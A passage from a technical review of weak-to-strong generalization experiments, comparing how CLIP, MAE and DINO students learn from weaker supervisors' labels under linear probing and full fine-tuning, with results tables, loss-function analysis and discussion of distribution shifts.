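| ResNet-18 | 55.22% | 66.80% | 72.25% | 89% |
| ResNet-26 | 57.2% | 67.26% | 71.84% | 86% |
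| ResNet-34 | 59.96% | 68.53% | 72.06% | 85% |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 69.47% | 71.53% | 72.47% | 63% |

The best supervisor is 18 points more accurate than the worst, but their prototype students differ by only 0.6 points. CLIP probably determines the students' accuracy, with the prototypes starting so near their final positions that the weak labels move them only a little. If the students learned the classes mainly from their supervisors, the gap between them should be much larger. The distilled probe doesn't have the advantage of starting near its final position, and its accuracy rises by 5.6 points over the same range of supervisors.

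Averaging could also make a student's accuracy nearly the same across supervisors. In the two-cloud model, a student trained on labels with 30% random errors came within a point of its ceiling, so when features separate the classes well, large differences between supervisors can have little effect on student accuracy. The probe's results weaken this explanation, because the probe averages over the same images with the same features and its accuracy still depends on its supervisor. But the two methods may also differ in how closely they fit the labels by the end of training.

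Two measurements would largely settle the matter. The first is the zero-shot accuracy of the same CLIP model with the same prompt on the same test images. If it is about 72%, the weak labels added nothing on Clipart, and if it is about 68%, they added about 4 points. The second is the accuracy of prototypes trained the same way but from random initial vectors, which would show how much of the result depends on the class names.

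It is also unclear which student produced these numbers. The table labels its prototype students "BLIP", after another model trained on images and text, but the accompanying discussion doesn't mention BLIP. The ceiling of 74.27% is the same as in the main CLIP results, so the label is probably a mistake. For a second DomainNet table, the confusion is in the text, which describes the method as both "BLIP-based" and CLIP in the same phrase. If the supervisor test did use BLIP, the student's accuracy would still be flat, but the PGR values would be calculated from the wrong ceiling and the missing baseline would be BLIP's zero-shot accuracy.

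The second DomainNet table suggests that class names don't fully explain flat results. Its Quickdraw supervisor is 3.7 points weaker than the one in the main results (42.98%), yet the student reaches 47.89%, almost the same as in the main results. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on these drawings is far too low to keep a student at that level. The ceiling is near 50% in both tables, so the limit on Quickdraw more likely comes from how well the image features separate the drawings.

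### CLIP as its own supervisor

If the gains come mostly from CLIP's own knowledge, CLIP should be able to improve without an outside supervisor. Feng and colleagues tested this with pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions used as training labels. CLIP classifies unlabelled images zero-shot, and the method keeps only predictions above a confidence threshold. Training then adjusts a small correction $r_k$ to each class's text embedding $t_k$, so that the classifier uses $t_k + r_k$. Both encoders stay frozen. The student is nearly the same as in prototype learning, which also shifts class vectors that start from text embeddings. The main difference is the source of the labels.

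| Domain | Zero-shot | After training on own pseudo-labels | Li and colleagues' prototype student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 67.8% | 71.8% | 73.10% |
| Infograph | 42.6% | 46.3% | 46.14% |
| Painting | 55.2% | 63.7% | 71.80% |
| Quickdraw | 12.5% | 12.0% | 47.96% |
| Real | 81.7% | 82.6% | 85.41% |
| Sketch | 58.6% | 62.0% | 64.01% |

Without a supervisor, CLIP ends within about 2 points of the prototype students on Clipart, Infograph and Sketch, the three domains where those students gained most over their supervisors. The results come from two papers that used different training images and perhaps different backbones, so small differences mean little. With a backbone specified as ViT-B/16 and the domain prompt, Feng and colleagues got 76.5% on Clipart from self-training, more than the 75.12% that Li and colleagues' student reached with a supervisor.

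On Quickdraw, about seven in eight of CLIP's zero-shot predictions are wrong, and training on them achieves nothing. This fits the theory of self-training on two-cloud data, whose guarantee requires a reasonably accurate initial labeller. A supervisor with 46.70% accuracy, however, provides labels good enough to learn from.

Noisy supervision can also come from text. *LatteCLIP* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP without human labels, on image descriptions written by a large multimodal model. Fine-tuning directly on the descriptions worked poorly because CLIP overfitted to errors in them. *LatteCLIP* therefore uses class prototypes, as Li and colleagues did, to control how much each description influences the result.

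### Zero-shot and probe accuracy

Across CLIP models of different sizes, zero-shot and linear-probe accuracy rise together. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained CLIP models on up to two billion image-text pairs and found that both follow power laws in the total compute used for pretraining. For zero-shot classification on ImageNet the error is

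$$E = \beta C^{\alpha}$$

with $C$ the compute and $\alpha = -0.16$ for OpenAI's CLIP models. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the error by $10^{-0.16} = 0.69$. For their own models, trained on public data with the same architectures, $\alpha$ was −0.11 and the factor is 0.78. They suspect that the pretraining data caused the difference.

Students follow the same trend in the little evidence available. In Cai and colleagues' tests, zero-shot accuracy averaged over the six DomainNet domains rises from 57.8% with ViT-B/16 to 63.2% with ViT-L/14. In Li and colleagues' Clipart test, moving from ViT-B/16 to a ViT-L backbone raised the ceiling by 3.2 points and the prototype student by 4.3. Because a larger CLIP model is better on all these measures, such comparisons can't show how much of the student's gain comes from more separable features and how much from a better starting classifier.

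Cai and colleagues trained probes on ViT-B/16 features with 1 to 32 true labels per class. In five of the six domains, a probe needed between 4 and 16 labelled images per class to match the zero-shot classifier. On Quickdraw it needed only one, because zero-shot accuracy was at most 14.9% and the one-label probe reached 15.2%. With 32 labels per class, the Quickdraw probe reached 49.4%, close to Li and colleagues' 49.92% ceiling.

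The drawings are therefore much more separable in CLIP's features than its zero-shot accuracy implies. The text encoder puts the class names in the wrong places among them, perhaps because few web captions accompany twenty-second doodles. Probe accuracy on true labels predicts a student with just below 50% accuracy on Quickdraw, which is what weak supervision produced, whereas ranking domains by zero-shot accuracy would predict a useless student.

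## Linear probing against full fine-tuning

Most of the pretrained image students so far had frozen backbones, so they could learn only distinctions already present in their features. Full fine-tuning removes this limit because training on the weak labels can also change the features. This may make the classes easier to separate, but it also gives the student new ways to reproduce its supervisor's mistakes.

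### How weak labels move a backbone

Besides the class weights $w_k$, full fine-tuning changes the backbone's weights $\theta$, using the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_i \sum_k (p_{ik} - \tilde y_{ik})\,\nabla_\theta (w_k \cdot z_i)$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability the student gives class $k$ for image $i$, $\tilde y_{ik}$ is the weak label and $z_i$ is the feature vector. Each image contributes to the backbone's gradient in proportion to the difference between the student's prediction and the weak label, whether or not the label is correct.

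Suppose the pretrained features map 50 huskies and 50 malamutes to the same point, and the supervisor labels 70% of each breed correctly. A probe has to make the same prediction for all 100 dogs, so it gets 50% right, and its cross-entropy on the supervisor's labels is 0.693. If fine-tuning builds a feature that separates the breeds, the student can predict "70% husky" for the huskies and "70% malamute" for the malamutes. Its loss falls to 0.611 and its accuracy rises to 100%. The student can lower the loss further only by fitting the supervisor's errors. If it fits all of them, its loss is zero and its accuracy is 70%.

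Copying the mistakes therefore lowers the loss by more than seven times as much as learning the breeds did. Accuracy can still rise first, because the pretrained backbone may already be close to a feature for the breeds, such as ear shape, while the supervisor's mistakes may depend on many small quirks that take longer to learn. With enough training and labels, the model learns to copy the mistakes because doing so reduces the loss more.

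Fine-tuning should help most on backbones whose features separate the classes poorly. If the features already group 100 huskies together, well away from the malamutes, and 70 of the huskies are labeled correctly, a linear probe gets all 100 right. Fine-tuning can't improve on that, but it can lower accuracy to 70% by fitting the wrong labels.

Burns and colleagues saw the student's accuracy rise and then fall in language models. When supervisor and student were close in size, accuracy usually rose throughout training. When the student was much larger, its accuracy often peaked and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so memorising individual labels can't explain the fall. It must have been learning general rules for predicting the supervisor's answers.

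These students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, as in the test on science questions. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and its student agrees with it 75% of the time, both models make the same mistake on at least 15% of the examples.

Stopping training at peak accuracy is hard without true labels. Held-out weak labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels, so agreement with them can keep rising while true accuracy falls. On the language tasks, stopping at the true peak raised PGR by 10 percentage points compared with stopping based on held-out weak labels. Freezing the backbone reduces this problem, since a linear probe can learn only the mistakes that a linear function of the features can reproduce.

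### MAE and DINO under the two procedures

The table gives ImageNet accuracy with true labels for the masked autoencoder (MAE) and DINOv2. The ViT-B row comes from *Improving Masked Autoencoders by Learning Where to Mask* (2023), the ViT-L row from He and colleagues, and the DINOv2 row from Oquab and colleagues.

| Backbone | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE ViT-B/16 | 63.7% | 83.3% | 19.6 points |
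| MAE ViT-L/16 | 73.5% | 84.9% | 11.4 points |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | 86.5% | 88.5% | 2.0 points |

DINOv2 ViT-g/14 is much larger than the MAE networks and was trained on far more images, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that its training method is better. The last column is more informative because it shows that fine-tuning adds little accuracy to DINOv2, whose features already separate the classes, but a great deal to MAE.

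The original DINO also scores well above MAE on linear probes. For ViT-B networks, *Stare at What You See* (2022) lists 78.2% for DINO and 68.0% for an MAE pretrained for twice as long as the one in the table. Oquab and colleagues found that the small DINO ViT-S/8 beat the much larger MAE ViT-H/14 by 79.2% to 76.6%. With a nearest-neighbour classifier the gap was far wider, at 78.6% to 49.4%. MAE's score there is below AlexNet's 56.6%, so images of the same class are not close together in its features.

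He and colleagues got the clearest separation of the two measures by changing MAE's pretraining while keeping the backbone's architecture fixed at ViT-L/16:

| Change in pretraining | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder with 1 block | 65.5% | 84.8% |
| Decoder with 8 blocks (default) | 73.5% | 84.9% |
| Backbone also processes placeholders for hidden patches | 59.6% | 84.2% |

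Kaiming He and colleagues found that making an autoencoder's decoder deeper raised probe accuracy by 8 points and fine-tuned accuracy by 0.1. They explain that an autoencoder's last layers specialise in reconstructing pixels, which is of little use for recognising objects. A deep decoder can do this reconstruction and leave more abstract features in the backbone. With a shallow decoder, the backbone's own last layers have to do it, and a probe reads its features from those layers. Fine-tuning can adapt them to recognition, so the difference nearly disappears.

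*Improving Masked Autoencoders by Learning Where to Mask* gives a similar result. Learning which patches to hide, instead of hiding them at random, raised probe accuracy from 63.7% to 66.7% but fine-tuned accuracy only from 83.26% to 83.32%. With only 30% of the labels for fine-tuning, the gain was 0.19 points, still far smaller than under probing.

A low probe score therefore has at least two possible explanations. The backbone may lack the information needed to tell the classes apart, or it may hold that information in a form that a linear classifier can't use. Probing alone can't distinguish these cases.

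### What the hypothesis predicts for an MAE student

Linear probes on frozen features have accuracy ceilings of 68.0% for MAE and 78.2% for DINO. With AlexNet as supervisor, the MAE student can gain at most 11.4 points and the DINO student 21.6. If each recovered half of its gap, MAE would gain 5.7 points and DINO 10.8. With a supervisor at 80% accuracy, an MAE probe should score about 12 points below the supervisor even if it were trained on true labels.

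The prediction for a fully fine-tuned student depends on whether weak-to-strong gains require classes to be linearly separable before training. If they do, an MAE student should still gain less than a DINO student, and should gain nothing under a supervisor with 80% accuracy. If pretraining only needs to encode the class information somewhere in the backbone, an MAE student could beat that supervisor, because its fine-tuned ceiling is above 83%.

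### MAE students trained by Guo and colleagues

Guo and colleagues ran the fine-tuning half of this test. Besides training students from scratch on CIFAR-100, they fine-tuned an MAE ViT-B on weak labels for ImageNet and for iNaturalist, which has 437,513 training photographs of 8,142 species. The ImageNet supervisor was a ResNet-50 with 80.36% accuracy. The iNaturalist supervisor's accuracy can be calculated from the reported gain of 4.57 points.

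| | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 80.36% | 67.42% |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 82.32% | 71.57% |
| Student, Burns and colleagues' confidence loss | 82.38% | 71.73% |
| Student, adaptive confidence loss | 82.51% | 71.99% |
| Ceiling, true labels only | 83.53% | 75.28% |

Ordinary distillation gives a PGR of 62% on ImageNet and 53% on iNaturalist. These students used weak labels alone.

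A linear probe on the original features could not have matched the student's accuracy. With true labels, an MAE ViT-B probe reaches 68.0% on ImageNet, more than 12 points below the supervisor. For iNaturalist, Guo and colleagues name the 2018 version in their text, though their table says 2019. On the 2018 version, Oquab and colleagues measured only 31.0% for a probe on the larger MAE ViT-H/14. The student in Guo and colleagues' experiment ended more than 40 points higher, so fine-tuning must have changed the features a great deal.

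The strict version of the hypothesis therefore fails for fine-tuned students, which can outperform their supervisor even when the classes aren't linearly separable in the pretrained features. The weaker version, that pretraining supplies useful information in some form, is still open because Guo and colleagues didn't train a randomly initialised ViT-B on the same weak labels. With 1.28 million labelled images, such a student might have learned many of the classes without pretraining. Kaiming He and colleagues trained a ViT-L from scratch on ImageNet's true labels and reached 82.5%, only 2.4 points below the same network with MAE pretraining.

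The weak labels may also have been unusually good. Guo and colleagues don't describe a separate set of images for the student, so the supervisor probably labelled the photographs it had trained on, as in their CIFAR-100 experiments. The result shows that a supervisor's labels can rebuild MAE's features, but it is weaker evidence that they could do so if 20% of them were wrong.

Two of the comparison methods show that a student with a trainable backbone can copy too much from its supervisor. FitNet trains the student to match the supervisor's intermediate features, and RKD trains it to match the supervisor's distances between images. On ImageNet, these students reached 81.02% and 80.98% accuracy, gaining only about a third as much as the student trained by ordinary distillation. A student trained to represent images as its supervisor does may lose some of the advantages of its own pretraining.

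### The adaptive confidence loss

The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues mixes two targets, the weak label and the student's own hard prediction:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

Here $f$ is the student's class probabilities, $f_w$ the supervisor's, and $\hat f$ the student's most probable class. Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ gradually from zero over the first 20% of training, so that the student learned something about the task before the loss reinforced its predictions. For the largest students, $\alpha$ ended at 0.75. On language tasks with a large gap between supervisor and student, stopping training when true accuracy peaked, instead of choosing the stopping point by weak labels, improved PGR by about 15 points under ordinary training but by only about 5 points with this loss. This is consistent with the loss reducing the student's copying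 of the supervisor.

Guo and colleagues replace the fixed weight $\alpha$ with one that depends on the image:

$$\beta(x) = \frac{\exp(\text{CE}(f,\hat f))}{\exp(\text{CE}(f,\hat f)) + \exp(\text{CE}(f,\hat f_w))}$$

where $\hat f_w$ is the supervisor's most probable class. The weight is meant to let a confident student rely on its own prediction, but the published formula does the opposite. Let $p_s$ be the probability the student gives its own top class and $p_w$ the probability it gives the supervisor's top class. The cross-entropy with a hard label is minus the logarithm of that label's probability, so the formula simplifies to

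$$\beta(x) = \frac{p_w}{p_s + p_w}$$

The weight on the student's own prediction, $\beta$, can't exceed 0.5 because $p_w$ can't exceed $p_s$. It is smallest when the student disagrees most confidently with the supervisor. Suppose the student assigns a photograph a 90% probability of malamute and 5% of husky, while the supervisor's top class is husky. Then $\beta$ is about 0.05, and the weak label gets 95% of the weight. If the student's probabilities were 50% for malamute and 45% for husky, $\beta$ would be 0.47.

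A missing minus sign in front of each cross-entropy would explain the mismatch. With the signs added, $\beta$ becomes $p_s/(p_s+p_w)$, which is 0.95 in the first example and matches the description. Guo and colleagues also plot $\beta$ during training, and it reaches 0.5 for more images as the student comes to agree with its supervisor. Both versions of the formula equal 0.5 when the two models agree, so the plot can't be used to tell which one they used.

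If the experiments used the published formula, its benefit probably came from images on which the models agreed. When the supervisor gives 60% husky and the student also ranks husky first, the combined target is 80% husky, so the loss raises the target's confidence in an answer that both models share. This is a milder intervention than encouraging the student to disagree with its supervisor.

The adaptive loss brought only small improvements. With the MAE students, it beat ordinary distillation by 0.19 points on ImageNet and 0.42 on iNaturalist, and Guo and colleagues mention no repeated runs for those results. On CIFAR-100, where they averaged three runs, it beat distillation by 0.2 to 1.4 points and the fixed-weight loss by 0.2 to 0.4. One practical advantage of the adaptive loss is that accuracy varied less with its temperature than with $\alpha$ in the fixed-weight loss.

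Guo and colleagues also claim that their method outperforms fine-tuning on the whole dataset with true labels. That claim rests on students that trained on true labels and weak labels together:

| MAE student | True labels only | True and weak labels | Weak labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.53% | 83.86% | 82.51% |
| iNaturalist | 75.28% | 76.03% | 71.99% |

With weak labels alone, every student stays below its ceiling, including the five CIFAR-100 students. The results from mixing weak and true labels show that a less accurate network's class probabilities can be a useful addition to true labels, but they don't measure weak-to-strong generalization.

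### Weak labels can make a concept more linear

Burns and colleagues tested directly whether weak labels improve a student's features, but only on language models. They compared several ways of training the same strong model and averaged test accuracy over a subset of their language tasks:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe with true labels on the pretrained model | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe with true labels | 78% |
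| Fine-tuning on true labels | 82% |

The first two rows both end with a linear probe trained on true labels, so the 6-point difference comes from how fine-tuning on weak labels changed the features. If fine-tuning had only added features that predict the supervisor's mistakes, they would have done little to improve a probe trained on true labels. Fine-tuning made the classes more linearly separable even though some of the weak labels were wrong. The improvement closes 60% of the gap between probing and fine-tuning with true labels.

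The 78% is also noticeably higher than the accuracy of the student that Burns and colleagues fine-tuned on weak labels and tested directly, so that student's features supported better answers than its output layer gave. Izmailov and colleagues found the same pattern on the Waterbirds photographs, where they improved a biased classifier by retraining only its last layer.

The 78% comes from a final probe that needs true labels, so it is not a weak-to-strong result. It measures how much of the task the student's features represent, but doesn't show how to extract that information when only weak labels exist. Burns and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on weak labels to make the concept more linear, then extracting it with a probe-based method. The second step would still have to avoid copying the supervisor.

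The experiment also looked only at the model's final activations. An earlier layer might already have represented the task linearly, in which case fine-tuning may have moved existing information to the last layer without creating new features. MAE makes this plausible, since its last layers specialise in the pretraining task. A control with the same fine-tuning on shuffled labels would also help, because training on text from the task can improve features without any labels. In a separate experiment on judging chatbot replies, PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 points when Burns and colleagues first trained the strong model to predict the text of the replies, ignoring which one people preferred.

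### Probing first and fine-tuning afterwards

A new classifier usually starts with random weights, so the first steps of full fine-tuning can damage good features. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain this with a two-layer linear model. Suppose the correct answer is $x_1 + x_2$, and the backbone already computes this sum as its only feature. The output weight starts at 0.5 instead of 1, and the training images vary only in $x_1$. A linear probe, which trains only the output weight, raises it to 1 and gives the correct answer for every input.

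Full fine-tuning changes both layers at once. Gradient descent with very small steps ends with an output weight of about 0.83 and distorts the backbone, which was correct before training, so that it computes $1.20x_1 + x_2$. The output weight times the backbone's weight on $x_1$ is still right, so the model fits the training images perfectly, but it now responds to $x_2$ with a strength of 0.83.

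With true labels, Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on ordinary test images (85% against 83%, averaged over ten datasets) but less accurate on images unlike the training data (59% against 66%). Linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) addresses this by training a probe on the frozen features, then using it as the starting classifier for full fine-tuning. LP-FT did about 1 point better than fine-tuning on the ordinary images and 10 points better on the unusual ones. It also changed the features 10 to 100 times less than fine-tuning did.

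Burns and colleagues tried LP-FT on weak labels and got no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA, which restricts the change in each layer's weights to a low-rank matrix, didn't help either. They call these experiments preliminary and didn't fully tune each method.

One reason for the result may be specific to language models. Burns and colleagues initialized the classifier with the language model's output weights for the tokens "0" and "1" instead of random weights, which already avoids some of the damage that LP-FT is designed to prevent. MAE and DINO have no output weights for ImageNet's classes, so LP-FT has more damage to prevent on images.

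LP-FT also does nothing to stop the student from copying the supervisor's mistakes. In the earlier example, 100 huskies lie close together and 70 of them have the right label. A trained probe gives each one a 70% probability of being a husky. Each correct label then pushes that probability up with a strength of 0.3, and each wrong label pushes it down with a strength of 0.7. Both totals are 21, so they cancel for any change to the backbone that affects all the dogs alike. The loss can fall only through changes that treat the wrongly labelled huskies differently from the others, which means learning the supervisor's mistakes. The second stage can still learn to separate breeds that the frozen features mix, but if the probe is already good, it has little left to learn except those mistakes.

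### EleutherAI's probes

The research group EleutherAI repeated Burns and colleagues' language experiments with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. It fine-tuned both with LoRA, which let the features change within limits. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement.

EleutherAI also trained two kinds of probe on the supervisor's predictions, using frozen activations from the middle of Llama's 32 layers. One was a logistic regression with a penalty on its weights, and the other gave each example the answer favoured by its 50 nearest neighbours. Both did poorly on many datasets, sometimes with extremely low PGR, though they occasionally beat the fine-tuned student. EleutherAI also tried other layers and penalty strengths but found no clearly better setting.

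Using the probes to clean the labels didn't help either. EleutherAI tried removing the examples on which a probe disagreed most with the weak labels, usually 10%, and also tried fine-tuning the student on the probe's predictions instead of the supervisor's. Both did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels. A probe can clean labels well only if it is right more often than the supervisor on the examples where they differ.

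Burns and colleagues had better results with probes on language tasks. Their probe students followed the same general trends as fine-tuned ones, although fine-tuning gave higher accuracy. But their supervisors in that experiment were also probes on frozen activations, while EleutherAI's supervisor was a fine-tuned model. A fine-tuned supervisor may be more accurate than the best probe on the student's frozen activations, as the ResNet-50 was compared with any probe on MAE. EleutherAI doesn't report its probes' accuracy when trained on true labels, which would show whether this happened.

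### Separating the parts of a gain

Two extra probes on true labels would show where a fine-tuned student's gain comes from. Let $S$ be the supervisor's accuracy and $F$ the student's. Let $C_0$ be the accuracy of a true-label probe on the pretrained features, and $C_1$ the accuracy of the same kind of probe on the features after fine-tuning on weak labels. Then

$$F - S = (C_0 - S) + (C_1 - C_0) - (C_1 - F)$$

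The first term is the advantage over the supervisor that the pretrained features already provide. The second is how much the features improve during fine-tuning. The third is what the student loses because its output layer, trained on weak labels, doesn't make full use of its features. For a frozen student, $C_1$ equals $C_0$, so the second term is zero. A probe can therefore measure the first term and its own losses from label errors, but measuring the second term requires fine-tuning.

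For the ViT-B/8 student in the AlexNet experiment, the first term was 18.3 points and the loss was 10.7, leaving a gain of 7.6. For Guo and colleagues' MAE student on ImageNet, the first term was about −12.4 points. The student's output layer is a linear classifier on its final features, so the best linear classifier on those features must reach at least the student's 82.51%. Fine-tuning must have improved the features by at least 14.5 points, and the whole gain depends on that improvement.

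In the language experiment, the features improved by 6 points. DINO students may have less to gain, since DINOv2 improved by only 2 points when Oquab and colleagues fine-tuned it on true labels. A frozen probe is probably a good guide to what such backbones can achieve, and fine-tuning them on weak labels could easily lose more accuracy through copied mistakes than it gains. For MAE, a probe would miss most of what the student could learn.

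## Classes that the features do not separate

In most of the image experiments so far, the student had to recognise objects, which pretrained backbones represent unusually well. The gains could shrink or vanish on other tasks, such as counting objects, finding tumours in tissue or predicting which of two chatbot replies people will prefer.

### From ImageNet to other tasks

Burns and colleagues hope that weak supervision can bring out what a strong model already knows. For a frozen image backbone and a new task, the argument runs as follows:

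1. The weak labels contain some information about the true classes.
2. The student's features separate the true classes better than the supervisor does.
3. The probe learns the true classes from those features more readily than it learns the supervisor's mistakes.
4. The student therefore ends up more accurate than its supervisor.

AlexNet and DINO meet these conditions on ImageNet, where the ViT-B/8 student's gain suggests that the classes were easier to learn than many of AlexNet's mistakes. But ImageNet is a favourable case, because DINO was pretrained on its images. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues note that pretraining collections also typically include easy benchmarks such as Flowers-102 and Pets.

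A frozen backbone cannot acquire a concept that its features lack. A high PGR on ImageNet therefore shows that weak labels can elicit a salient concept, but it is no evidence that they can teach an absent one. On another task, the classes may be missing from the features, present in a form that a linear probe can't use, or present alongside a stronger concept that fits the weak labels better. Training with true labels helps to tell these failures apart:

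| What goes wrong | Linear probe, true labels | More flexible classifier on the same features, true labels | Linear probe, weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classes are missing | Low | Low | Low |
| The classes are present, but not linearly | Low | High | Low |
| A stronger concept fits the weak labels better | High | High | Low |

### Classes missing from the features

The table gives some of Odonnat and colleagues' linear-probe results for DINOv2 and DINOv3, all with true labels. The last column shows the gain from probing DINOv3 at the best location they tried.

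| Task | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | DINOv3, best place |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| EuroSAT (land use from satellites) | 97.4% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| Aircraft models | 70.3% | 78.9% | 83.0% |
| iWildCam (animals photographed by automatic cameras) | 70.1% | 67.1% | 72.9% |
| Quickdraw (doodles) | 59.6% | 61.0% | 68.0% |
| RxRx1 (cells under a microscope) | 4.8% | 5.1% | 10.0% |

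A task can look very different from object recognition and still be easy, as EuroSAT shows. RxRx1 is the clearest case of classes that the features do not separate. The probe has to tell which of more than 1,000 genetic treatments a group of cells received. Its accuracy of 5.1% is over 50 times better than guessing, so the features contain some information about the treatment. But a student built on them would be wrong about 19 times in 20.

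A high PGR can hide the fact that the features do not separate the classes. Suppose a supervisor scores 2.0% on RxRx1, its student 4.5% and the ceiling 5.1%. The PGR is 81%, although the student is almost always wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, by Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, reports a real case from its language experiments. One student answered 26.5% of multiple-choice medical questions correctly, against 25.7% for its supervisor and 27.6% for its ceiling. Its PGR was 42.6%, although it gained only 0.8 points over its supervisor.

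Labels can also limit accuracy. In *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026), linear probes on six backbones of similar size all scored between 53% and 56% on Places, a set of photographs sorted by type of scene. These similar scores suggest that the task itself limits accuracy, perhaps because one photograph can fit several scene types. On aircraft models, probes on the same backbones scored from 52% to 82%, so the differences there came from the features.

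*Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) compares current self-supervised backbones on VTAB, a benchmark that gives each probe 1,000 labelled images per task. Counting and distance are hard for all of them. VTAB's "specialised" tasks use satellite and medical images, and its "structured" tasks involve predicting properties such as the number of objects in a scene, their distance or their orientation.

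| Backbone (ViT-L) | ImageNet | Natural photographs | Specialised | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 85.4% | 75.5% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
| MAE | 75.5% | 60.1% | 80.2% | 45.4% |
| data2vec 2.0 | 72.7% | 51.9% | 77.8% | 46.5% |

DINOv2 leads data2vec 2.0 by 12.7 points on ImageNet but trails it by 4.0 points on the structured tasks. Choosing a student by its ImageNet probe would therefore give the wrong backbone for counting. These ceilings are probably too low, since 1,000 images are few for a probe on about 1,000 features, but that limit applies to all three backbones.

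Overall similarity between two backbones does not predict whether they will perform equally well on such tasks either. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) tests probes that predict continuous physical measurements from frozen features. On photographs of hands, DINOv2 and DINOv3 had very similar features, with a CKA of 0.88, but their probes differed in accuracy. CLIP and SigLIP 2 had a CKA of only 0.41, but their probes were equally accurate. CKA depends mostly on the directions in which features vary most, so it can miss differences in information that both backbones represent weakly.

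### Classes that a linear probe cannot use

Some forms of the features do contain information about distance. *DINOv3* reports that a linear predictor trained on each patch's feature vector recovered the depth of the scene at that patch. On KITTI, a set of street scenes, the error with DINOv3's features was 0.278 metres lower than with DINOv2's. This is compatible with the poor VTAB results, because a classifier that gets one vector for the whole image can lose information that remains in the separate patches, and VTAB's distance tasks differ from predicting depth at each patch.

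Lowe and colleagues measured how much a probe can lose this way. Besides a linear probe, they trained an attentive probe, which adds a small trainable block that learns how to weigh and combine the patch vectors before classifying. The backbone stays frozen in both cases. On iNat21, a large set of plant and animal photographs, the results were:

| Backbone (ViT-L) | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Difference |
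|---|---|---|---|
| CAPI | 47.6% | 80.7% | 33.1 points |
| MAE | 51.8% | 76.3% | 24.5 points |
| DINOv2 | 83.2% | 87.3% | 4.1 points |

With a supervisor at 60%, a linear student on CAPI's features could not gain anything, while an attentive student could gain up to about 20 points. Some of this difference may come from the attentive student's extra block, which has many more weights than a linear probe and could learn distinctions of its own. Those weights would also make it easier for the student to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

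The class information may also lie in an earlier part of the network. Odonnat and colleagues found that probing the best point in the network instead of the final output helped more on harder datasets (rank correlation 0.87). For DINOv3 on RxRx1, it doubled the accuracy, but only to 10%. They picked the best point by test accuracy, so these gains are upper bounds. A weak-to-strong experiment could only pick it by agreement with held-out weak labels, which might favour a point that is good for imitating the supervisor.

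The other option is to change the features. For specialised medical images, *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) recommends that future work go beyond linear probing to fine-tuning methods that change few weights. Fine-tuning can work with weak labels, at least on object classes. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned MAE students, they outperformed a supervisor that no probe on the students' original features could match.

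### A stronger concept that fits the weak labels

A high ceiling doesn't guarantee a gain. Suppose the task is to tell deer from boar in photographs, half of them taken at night, and the features encode both the animal and the time of day with almost no noise. The supervisor tends to answer "deer" by day and "boar" at night. It is always right when the time of day suggests the correct animal, and it follows the time of day in 60% of cases when that suggests the wrong one. Its labels are correct for 70% of the images but match the time of day for 80%.

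Let $a$ be $+1$ for deer and $-1$ for boar, let $b$ be $+1$ for day and $-1$ for night, and let $s_a$ and $s_b$ be the strengths with which the features represent them. For a new image, the averaging probe from the two-cloud model computes a score of

$$0.4\,s_a^2\,a + 0.6\,s_b^2\,b$$

The factors 0.4 and 0.6 come from the 70% and 80% agreement. If both strengths are equal, the second term always outweighs the first, so the student classifies every photograph by the time of day and gets 50%, well below its supervisor. If the features represent the animal twice as strongly, the first term outweighs the second and the student gets 100%. The ceiling is close to 100% in both cases, so a probe on true labels would not reveal the difference. A probe trained until it fits the weak labels as well as possible classifies by the time of day at either strength.

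Misleading backgrounds, such as the water in the Waterbirds photographs, are natural examples of a rival concept. A supervisor can also create one by making systematic mistakes on images unlike its training images.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar images

Jeon and colleagues trained AlexNet on images from one set of conditions and used it to label images from another. The new conditions were new camera locations in iWildCam, a new hospital in Camelyon17 (tissue patches with or without tumour), and a later period in FMoW (satellite images of buildings and land use). They trained the student, a linear classifier on frozen DINO ViT-B/8, on 70% of the images from the new conditions and tested it on another 20%. The table gives averages over 10 runs and includes ImageNet as the case without a shift. RAVEN is their own method, used in the table with three supervisors.

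| Dataset | AlexNet | Ordinary student | RAVEN student | Ceiling | PGR, ordinary | PGR, RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% | 4% | 16% |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% | 2% | 22% |
| FMoW | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% | −1% | 10% |
| ImageNet | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 74.5% | 61% | 66% |

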